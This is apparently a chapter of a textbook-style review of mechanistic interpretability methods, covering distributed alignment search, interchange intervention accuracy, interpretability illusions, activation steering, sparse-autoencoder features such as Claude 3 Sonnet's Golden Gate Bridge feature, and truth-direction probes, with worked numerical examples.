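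Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses how many directions, k, the variable may occupy, and puts them in the rows of a matrix R. The directions are at right angles to one another and have length one. The activation after the swap is

h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. With one direction, this amounts to erasing the base's component along it and adding the source's. Erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (3, 1) left (1.44, −1.08). If the source's component is −1, the swap gives (1.44, −1.08) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, −1.88). The network's parameters stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's.

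Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first works out whether each pair matches. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions in the first layer that gave an IIA of 1.00, whereas the best result from swapping groups of neurons was 0.73. In the same layer, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored at most 0.52, about chance. The researchers computed these scores on the same swaps they used to train the rotation, so the scores don't show how well the directions work on new swaps.

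### Choices that affect the score

A larger experiment shows how much a researcher has to decide. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on a task where it should say yes if a price falls within a given range and no otherwise. Four algorithms would solve the task perfectly. These are their best scores across the layers and positions tested:

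| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A random rotation gets a score of about 0.60, so the midpoint algorithm's 0.70 is weaker support than it might seem. Alpaca's errors tend to limit the score, because the algorithms always give the correct answer and Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

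The algorithms that compare the price with the limits scored highest at layer 10 shortly after the price, and at the last token in later layers. Scores were lower at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that the model makes the comparison near the price and later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also ran the search on the token before the price, where a high score would have meant that something was wrong with the test, because the model can't have made the comparison yet.

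If the swapped subspace has too few dimensions, the swap replaces only part of the variable. With too many, it may also transfer other information, and swapping the entire activation is ordinary patching. Researchers using standard DAS have to try several sizes. Wu and colleagues had the search learn the size, and found that each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

DAS trains the rotation to produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, so the rotation should be tested on new inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range $5.49–$8.49 and tested it on $2.51–$5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the new one. Another rotation still scored 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", so the directions don't just encode the word that the model is about to produce.

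*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a less successful search for the digit carried from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic. Each pair of problems differed in the carry entering one column but had the same preceding output digit and the same carry leaving the column, so a correct swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. Few other effects could produce that result. The researchers used a separate tuning set to choose among three training runs, then fixed the intervention. On held-out problems, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

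A random rotation shows what the score would be without any search. At the location where Alpaca's two-limit algorithm scored 0.83, a random rotation scored 0.53. But a trained search is much more flexible than a random rotation, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison. It trains a second search on the same pairs of sentences with the labels reversed. If the second search also does well, the method can probably produce either answer. A very flexible search can even score perfectly on untrained networks, and a swap may push activations outside their normal range, so a high score needs further checks.

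### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that the algorithm describes the network slightly wrongly on every input, or that it is right about most inputs and wrong about the rest. To tell these cases apart, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. They look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

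They first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute

answer = (A and B) or C

where A, B and C are each true half the time. At one location, swapping a supposed copy of the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The method found a group of inputs for which "A and B" was nearly always false. On those inputs, the answer is simply C, so a location that holds only C looks like one that holds the answer. If A, B and C are independent, such a location should score about 81% over all inputs, close to what the researchers observed. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" separated A from B. The network therefore computes the formula as written and not an equivalent one, such as (A or C) and (B or C).

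The method also works on models that the researchers didn't train. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of possible input pairs had a link. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three statements and the last, and failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features extracted from the model's activations selected inputs with an IIA of 98%. These classifiers matter because the inputs in the original groups were chosen for their successful swaps, so those groups would have high scores even if the pattern were partly luck.

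A high score within a group can also be uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tested a set of directions meant to encode the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. If both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the language shouldn't change, so a swap that did nothing would pass. The failures between groups are much more informative, and Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the directions don't represent language in general.

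The method depends on the researcher's starting hypothesis, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. They expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### How many swaps are enough

Most papers report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a sample of possible swaps. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of the accuracy over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws them independently, a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ requires at most

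n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 swaps. It doesn't hold if a researcher checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good. It also assumes only one test. Someone who tries 80 combinations of layer and position and reports the best can correct for the search by dividing δ by 80, which raises the requirement to about 1,600 swaps for each combination. The swaps must also be independent, so a million pairs made from the same 1,000 inputs don't count as a million swaps.

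Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. One version narrows quickly when the results vary little. In an experiment on handwritten digits, it needed 64 trials to establish that a simplified network was at least 90% faithful to the original, while a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141.

The same experiment shows how much the score depends on how the swaps are chosen. The simplified network kept 256 of the original's 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, but when the chance was 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different swaps, so a report of IIA should say how the researcher chose them. As Asiaee acknowledges, a narrow interval makes the score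 more certain but doesn't show that the algorithm is the right explanation.

### What a high score supports

A high IIA on fresh, informative swaps supports the claim that a particular part of the network plays the role of one variable in a given algorithm, on inputs like those tested. It doesn't rule out other algorithms. Alpaca's results support both an algorithm with one comparison and an algorithm with two, which are compatible because the simpler one leaves out a step. Wu and colleagues say that even a score of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score doesn't prove that the variable is absent, since the network might store it in a nonlinear form or follow an untested algorithm.

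Directions that pass the test may also store something other than the variable they were tested for. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a version of BERT that had learned, for example, that "in a taxi" implies "in a car". They found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word implies the other. Within those directions, they found a smaller set that carried the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97–0.98. The model was storing the two words side by side, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same test on the network that compared pairs of objects gave about 0.51, so the directions that stored whether the objects matched did not also store the first object's identity.

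For pythia-1b, the swaps by Yao and colleagues support the claim that one head's output carries a two-valued variable along a single direction, and that the model later uses this variable to choose between verb forms. The swaps do not show whether the variable is the subject's number or the form of the upcoming verb.

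## Checking that an intervention reveals the network's normal working

A swap can change a network's answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts and still mislead us about how the network normally reaches that answer. The alignment map, which picks out the part of the activation to swap, may be doing the computation itself. The swap may activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Or it may create an activation that no input would produce.

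### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation to pick out a variable's directions, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any function will do if it is reversible, since the researcher has to turn the edited values back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the function can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

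- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

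None of these assumptions concerns how the network reaches its answers. To see why they are enough, consider again the network that adds three numbers, and suppose a researcher wrongly believes that it starts by adding the last two. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation, add the last two numbers, and write 5 in one slot and a record of the input in the others. The researcher then replaces the 5 with 12, the corresponding sum for the input (4, 5, 7), and runs the map backwards. The output should now be 13. Some activation makes the network output 13, and the map can return that activation, so the swap succeeds even though the map did both additions. The proof uses this kind of construction layer by layer.

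Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks of different depths. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores only whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other person. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random parameters, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had learned nothing and so fail the theorem's fifth assumption. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task and so aren't using any algorithm to do it.

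The largest model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, and a linear map came close to it only at the end. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the best score any map can reach. Powerful probes raised the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about them never produced an agreed solution.

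The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, even the non-linear maps scored only about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. The maps for indirect object identification also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, so testing on new names would reveal that these maps do not generalize.

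### Allowing only linear maps

One response is to allow only rotations and other linear maps, as researchers using DAS normally do. The experiments give some support for this restriction, because the linear map's score followed the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy much more closely than the non-linear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them to think the information is encoded linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally. However, linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

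The restriction is also a problem if some variables aren't stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers arranged in a helix, and recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The circle is a weaker counterexample than the recurrent networks, because if it lies in a plane, a rotation can pick out the plane's two directions so that an intervention can swap one day for another. The recurrent networks are more serious because there may be no set of directions that isolates a variable the network stores non-linearly.

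In the network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly at all three. The network may still have stored whether each pair matched, in a form that a linear map couldn't reach, or the non-linear map may have worked it out from whatever information remained. The scores would be the same either way, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. A linear map is reasonable for grammatical number in pythia-1b, where one direction carries nearly all of the relevant signal. In general, though, a linear map's failure is poor evidence that a variable is absent.

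### Opening a dormant pathway

A swap along a single direction can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would change the output if it had any other value. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

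Suppose we now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give if its input had changed to 5, yet the third unit still holds 1. The size of the swap depends on how much the disconnected first unit differs between the inputs, but the swap changes the output by activating the dormant second unit.

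Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name to the output. The neurons of layer 8's MLP seemed to contribute almost nothing, yet DAS found a direction in their activations that appeared to carry the signal.

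To test whether the network normally uses the direction, Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation can't affect anything. If the network does use the direction, removing the part in those dimensions should barely weaken the swap's effect. They made the same comparison for a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8. The figures show how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference has gone and more than 100% means it has reversed.

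| What they swapped | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful account of how the model works. The MLP direction lost most of its effect. Another explanation they consider is that the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the swap changed only one. They find this implausible because the same would have to be true of practically every MLP layer between two components that exchange information.

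Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion is too broad because it covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They argue that the test for illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

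The three-unit network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a suitable rotation of its hidden layer, the "illusory" direction acts as the third unit, and the other two directions become a disconnected and dormant pair. So the example depends on treating the original units as special. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. This is a good answer to the objection if the claim is about a particular component. Swapping all of the layer-8 MLP's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, so the MLP doesn't normally carry the signal that reverses this preference, whatever one calls the direction that DAS found there.

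### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use comparison with a swap of the whole activation as a general check on interventions. They find that swapping only the part along a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark that tests interventions on linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for swapping the whole activation.

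For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a swap add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the activation's two entries, so w = (1, 1). Swapping everything changes the output by 1. Swapping along a direction d of length one changes it by

effect = (d·w)(d·Δ)

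For d = (0.924, 0.383), the effect is 1.307 × 0.924, or about 1.21. The effect for the perpendicular direction is −0.21. Swapping along d has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation because it also raises the activation's second entry by 0.35, although the two inputs don't differ in that entry.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead. Across fourteen models, swapping part of the last activation before the output had an effect far above that target with the usual loss and close to it with the new one, so most of the excess had come from the training objective.

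Comparing the effect of swapping a learned direction with that of swapping the entire activation can show that a place in the network matters much less than the direction suggests. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a direction learned at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 86% of the effect of changing the whole review, while swapping the entire activation there had 10%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the model's attention weights fixed, 89% of the learned direction's effect disappeared, so swapping the direction worked mostly by changing where the model attended. They advise against treating a learned direction as evidence that the network uses a place if swapping the entire activation there has no effect. Before reaching that conclusion, they try swapping the activation together with another part of the same layer, in case the two only work in combination.

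The size of an effect doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole activation, and the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. In pythia-1b, the agreement direction accounts for essentially all of the attention head's contribution, so there is no sign that its effect exceeds the head's. To rule out a dormant pathway as well, a researcher would need to show that the neurons through which the swap changes the verb also respond differently to singular and plural subjects in ordinary runs.

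### Activations that the network never produces

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the combination may not resemble either. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers swap single entries in enough pairs, some results will fall outside the original shape, for almost any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found edited activations outside the usual distribution in published experiments, including some that used DAS.

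Some of these divergences are harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 0.2 to 3 doesn't affect them, even if 3 never occurs alongside the activation's other values. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could invalidate a claim about the steps inside that layer.

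The harmful cases include edits that produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three neurons, which chooses class A if their total output is positive. Inputs from class A activate the first neuron or the second, and inputs from class B activate none. The third neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 for every natural input. The class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chooses class A, as a researcher would hope. But the only active neuron is the third, with an output of 0.5.

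Such an edit may also do damage that appears only in other contexts. An extended version of the example adds a context value just before the final choice. When that value is 0.5, the edited activation still leads to class A. When it is 0.8, the network chooses a third class, C, although none of the unedited activations would lead to C in that context. Researchers can't test every context, but it helps to search where failures seem likely. Asiaee describes a way to do this without biasing the overall score. The researcher draws some of the tests from suspected trouble spots, then gives those tests less weight. If half of all the tests come from trouble spots, no test needs to count more than twice as much as usual.

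Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train the alignment to keep edited activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average the natural activations that have the combination of values the swap should produce. They then add a penalty for the distance between the edited activation and that average:

total loss = ε × distance penalty + DAS loss

In Alpaca's task of judging whether a price falls within a range, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training using only a version of the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 on the paper's measure. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

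The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that all hidden pathways are gone. An edit can mislead even if it moves the activation only a short distance. In the three-unit network, the misleading swap moves the activation only half as far as the natural difference between the two inputs. It is therefore worth checking which neurons become active after an edit, as well as how far the activation has moved.

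### What steering shows

Steering adds a direction to an activation instead of swapping in a value from another input:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. If adding a supposed number direction makes pythia-1b prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinet", the addition is sufficient for that preference, in that context and at that strength. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. In the three-unit network, adding α to the dormant unit raises the output by 2α, so a researcher could produce any output by steering a unit that the network doesn't normally use. Swapping that unit's value between inputs would do nothing, because that value is always 0. A swap is therefore the better test of normal use.

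People often cite successful steering as evidence that networks represent concepts as directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz question that inference because a learned direction can control the output at a place where swapping the whole activation has no effect, though they tested swaps rather than steering. Model editing raises a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple change in the network's weights. Such a change could therefore make a model give a new answer to a factual question by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found earlier that such edits can work whether or not the edited weights contain the fact.

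How a researcher finds the direction also matters. Many steering directions are differences between the average activations of two groups of inputs, rather than directions trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying assumptions, swapping along such a direction has the same effect as swapping everything. But their result covers only small changes to which the network responds smoothly. In the three-neuron example from Grant and colleagues, adding a difference between averages at its natural strength still switches on a neuron that is normally silent.

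Strong amplification makes this more likely. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Suppose that the value a along pythia-1b's number direction is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and that a later neuron promotes "are" by

max(0, a − 5)

This neuron plays no part in ordinary agreement, because *a* never gets near 5. Adding 2 to a singular subject's value gives the normal plural value, and the neuron outputs 0. Adding 14 gives 13, so the neuron outputs 8 and the model may well choose "are". Very large additions can also shrink the rest of the activation, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each step. A researcher should report the effect at several strengths, starting with the normal difference between singular and plural. If "are" wins only at ten times that strength, the result is weak evidence of how the model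 normally makes verbs agree.

Using a natural strength does not establish what the direction represents. A direction that only promotes the word "are" would pass the test above. If the direction represents number, the same addition should also favour "were" over "was" and "have" over "has", without changing the tense. Benchmarks differ in whether they check for this. CausalGym scores an intervention by how far it moves the output towards the intended answer, which favours methods that look for the largest effect. RAVEL, which covers facts such as the language spoken in a city, also scores whether other attributes stay unchanged. Swapping the whole activation scores poorly on that measure because it transfers the other attributes too.

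### Controls for an intervention

For a swap or steering experiment on the subject's number in pythia-1b, the main controls are:

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeat the whole procedure on a copy with random parameters, including the search for directions | The copy also scores well |
| Random direction | Make an edit of the same size along random directions, and compare a learned direction with swapping the whole activation | Random edits do as well, or the learned direction works where swapping everything does not |
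| Normal range | Compare edited activations with those for real singular and plural phrases | Values lie outside the usual range, or normally silent neurons become active |
| Held-out inputs | Test on nouns and sentence patterns that played no part in finding the direction | The effect disappears with new nouns |
| Side effects | Check other verbs, tense and unrelated text | Only "is" and "are" change, or unrelated predictions change too |

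## Establishing recognition and classification

To recognise something is to respond to it as the same thing in whatever form it appears. A network that recognises the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to its name in several languages, to "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and, if it accepts images, to a photograph of it. To classify is to apply a criterion to cases, including cases that combine familiar properties in a new way. The person who memorised the forged vases can recognise them but has no criterion for classifying a new vase. Wu's table lists recognition under tracking and classification under application.

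### Cows with and without grass

A test of recognition starts with a target and an internal state that seems to respond to it. The researcher first keeps the target and varies the wording, language, medium and context to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the state responds when the target is present. The researcher then removes the target and keeps everything else the same to measure specificity, which is how reliably the target is present when the state responds. Finally, the researcher must intervene on the state to show that the network's answer depends on it.

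Context causes the most trouble because targets tend to come with the same surroundings. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, half of them with a cow. Grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the others. Here are invented response rates for three detectors, with their accuracy on that test and on a balanced one that has equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph:

| Detector responds to | Cow, grass | Cow, no grass | No cow, grass | No cow, no grass | Ordinary test | Balanced test |
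|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 96% | 94% | 6% | 4% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| Grass | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Cows on grass | 98% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 95.8% | 75.5% |

The grass detector responds no more often to a cow than to an empty field, yet it passes the ordinary test with an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%. On the balanced test it does no better than chance. The detector for cows on grass is harder to distinguish from the real cow detector, because their ordinary scores are almost the same. Its balanced score of 75.5% suggests moderate success, but the four response rates show that it misses nine out of ten cows that aren't on grass. A researcher should therefore report all four rates.

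Photographs of cows on beaches are rare and may differ from other photographs in distance or lighting, so it is better to paste the same cow onto several backgrounds and keep a copy of each background without the cow. Comparing images with and without the cow, on grass and off it, only distinguishes a cow detector from a grass detector. A detector of large animals would pass too, so the test also needs images of horses.

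To check that the state drives the answer, the researcher can copy the state's value from the run with the cow on the beach into a run with the empty beach. The network should now answer "cow", and its answers about the sand and the sea should stay the same.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known recognition result of this kind dates from 2024 and concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released that March. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took activations from the middle of the model and broke them down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

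x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is on the current token. The wᵢ are learned weights, and b and the bᵢ are constants. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the total activity, so most of the fᵢ are zero. Templeton and colleagues call each unit a feature. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

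One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check its sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues tested it on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The researchers call the language test a basic check and say they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

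To test the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations scored well, but the weaker ones included text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, objects that the feature's name gives a false sense of security because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The paper anticipates this objection by arguing that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Both points can be right if strong activations are rare. A claim about this feature should therefore include how active it has to be before it indicates the bridge.

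The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. They had already interpreted the feature from the texts that activated it, so the result is a successful prediction. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that the feature is a lever that the model actively exploits to produce its output. The experiment shows that changing the feature changes the output, but amplification this far outside the normal range can't show that the model ordinarily uses the feature. To test that, a researcher could swap the feature's values between a prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge and one about the Brooklyn Bridge, then ask the model which city the bridge is in. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that finding the representations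 doesn't show how the model uses them.

A less famous feature from the same paper better shows how to test recognition. It was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature could have represented Python, typing errors or faulty code, so Templeton and colleagues tested it on inputs that would distinguish these possibilities. It responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. Setting the feature to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output of the faulty code as if the fault weren't there.

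Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when the function added two numbers but not when it multiplied them, so the name alone can't explain the response. It also responded when "bar" only called another function that added. This comes close to classification because the cases share a criterion, which is that the function performs addition.

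Later work has found responses across even more varied presentations. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes that Tarng and colleagues reported in 2025. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to the lines of code that draw the eyes in a picture. The feature is therefore sensitive to eyes in many forms, but these examples don't show that it is specific to them. A colon usually has nothing to do with eyes, so a useful comparison would be the feature's response to the same characters in ordinary punctuation.

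### New combinations of familiar properties

To test classification, the researcher holds back whole combinations of features from training. For example, a detector for vertical layouts that was trained only on columns of ovals should also work on columns of rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran this test and three others in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts.

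Their pictures came in 18 kinds, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. Each kind had an invented name, such as "dax" for a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. The researchers used five image networks, three of which had already been trained extensively on other images. They trained a linear classifier on each network's final activations to name the kind, and separate linear detectors to identify each layout, shape and edge type.

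| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing only the layout, shape or edge changes the name to match | Passed, at about 98% |
| Type | A detector trained on some kinds works on kinds that were not in its training | Passed, at around 75% with one training kind per property and higher with several |
| Modularity | After the removal of one property, its detector fails and the others still work | Mostly passed |
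| Causation | After the removal of one property, the classifier confuses kinds that differ only in that property | All five networks failed |

Lovering and Pavlick also built a version of the cow problem into the training data by giving each kind its own colour in 99% of its pictures. They tested the networks on sets of pictures in which the colour stayed fixed while the layout, shape and edge changed. The pretrained networks still named 75% of these correctly, where chance is 5.6%. When colour matched kind in every training picture, they still followed shape about half the time. The drop doesn't prove that the networks lacked representations of shape because, as Lovering and Pavlick point out, a system with explicit symbols might also go by colour after training on such data.

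In the causation test, removing information about layout should have made a dax indistinguishable from a "slup", which differs from it only in layout. The classifier still told such kinds apart far above chance. It may have relied on different directions from the detectors, perhaps because the networks also represented each combination as a unit. Or the removal may have been incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick used one round of INLP, the erasure method that removes one set of directions at a time, and further rounds damaged every property at once. They say they can't tell whether the problem was in the representations or the removal. Incomplete removal seems a serious possibility, because Jiang's networks often kept a readable copy after a single erasure. Lovering and Pavlick's networks had states that classified new combinations correctly, but nobody has shown that the named answer came from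 those states.

### Truth directions

True statements have no subject matter or vocabulary in common, so a direction that separates them from false ones would be evidence of a fairly abstract criterion. Marks and Tegmark presented such evidence for simple factual statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark probed activations that patching had shown to affect the model's behaviour, and that their directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Garg's floors showed that wording alone can't explain most of the directions' scores.

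Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2024 that an earlier set of truth probes, by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on negated statements. Four statements show how that can happen:

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

An affirmative statement is true exactly when the city and country match, so a probe that detects only whether they match will classify the two affirmative statements correctly and the two negated ones incorrectly.

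Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. A probe would do this if it detected whether the terms in a statement match and ignored the negation. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

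Bürger and colleagues had already explained such failures with two directions that separate true statements from false ones: a reversing direction, whose sign flips when the statements are negated, and a general direction, whose sign doesn't. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction accounted for. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were about equal, and in later layers the general direction had the larger share. So the objection holds for probes of the early layers but, in this model, not for probes of the middle ones.

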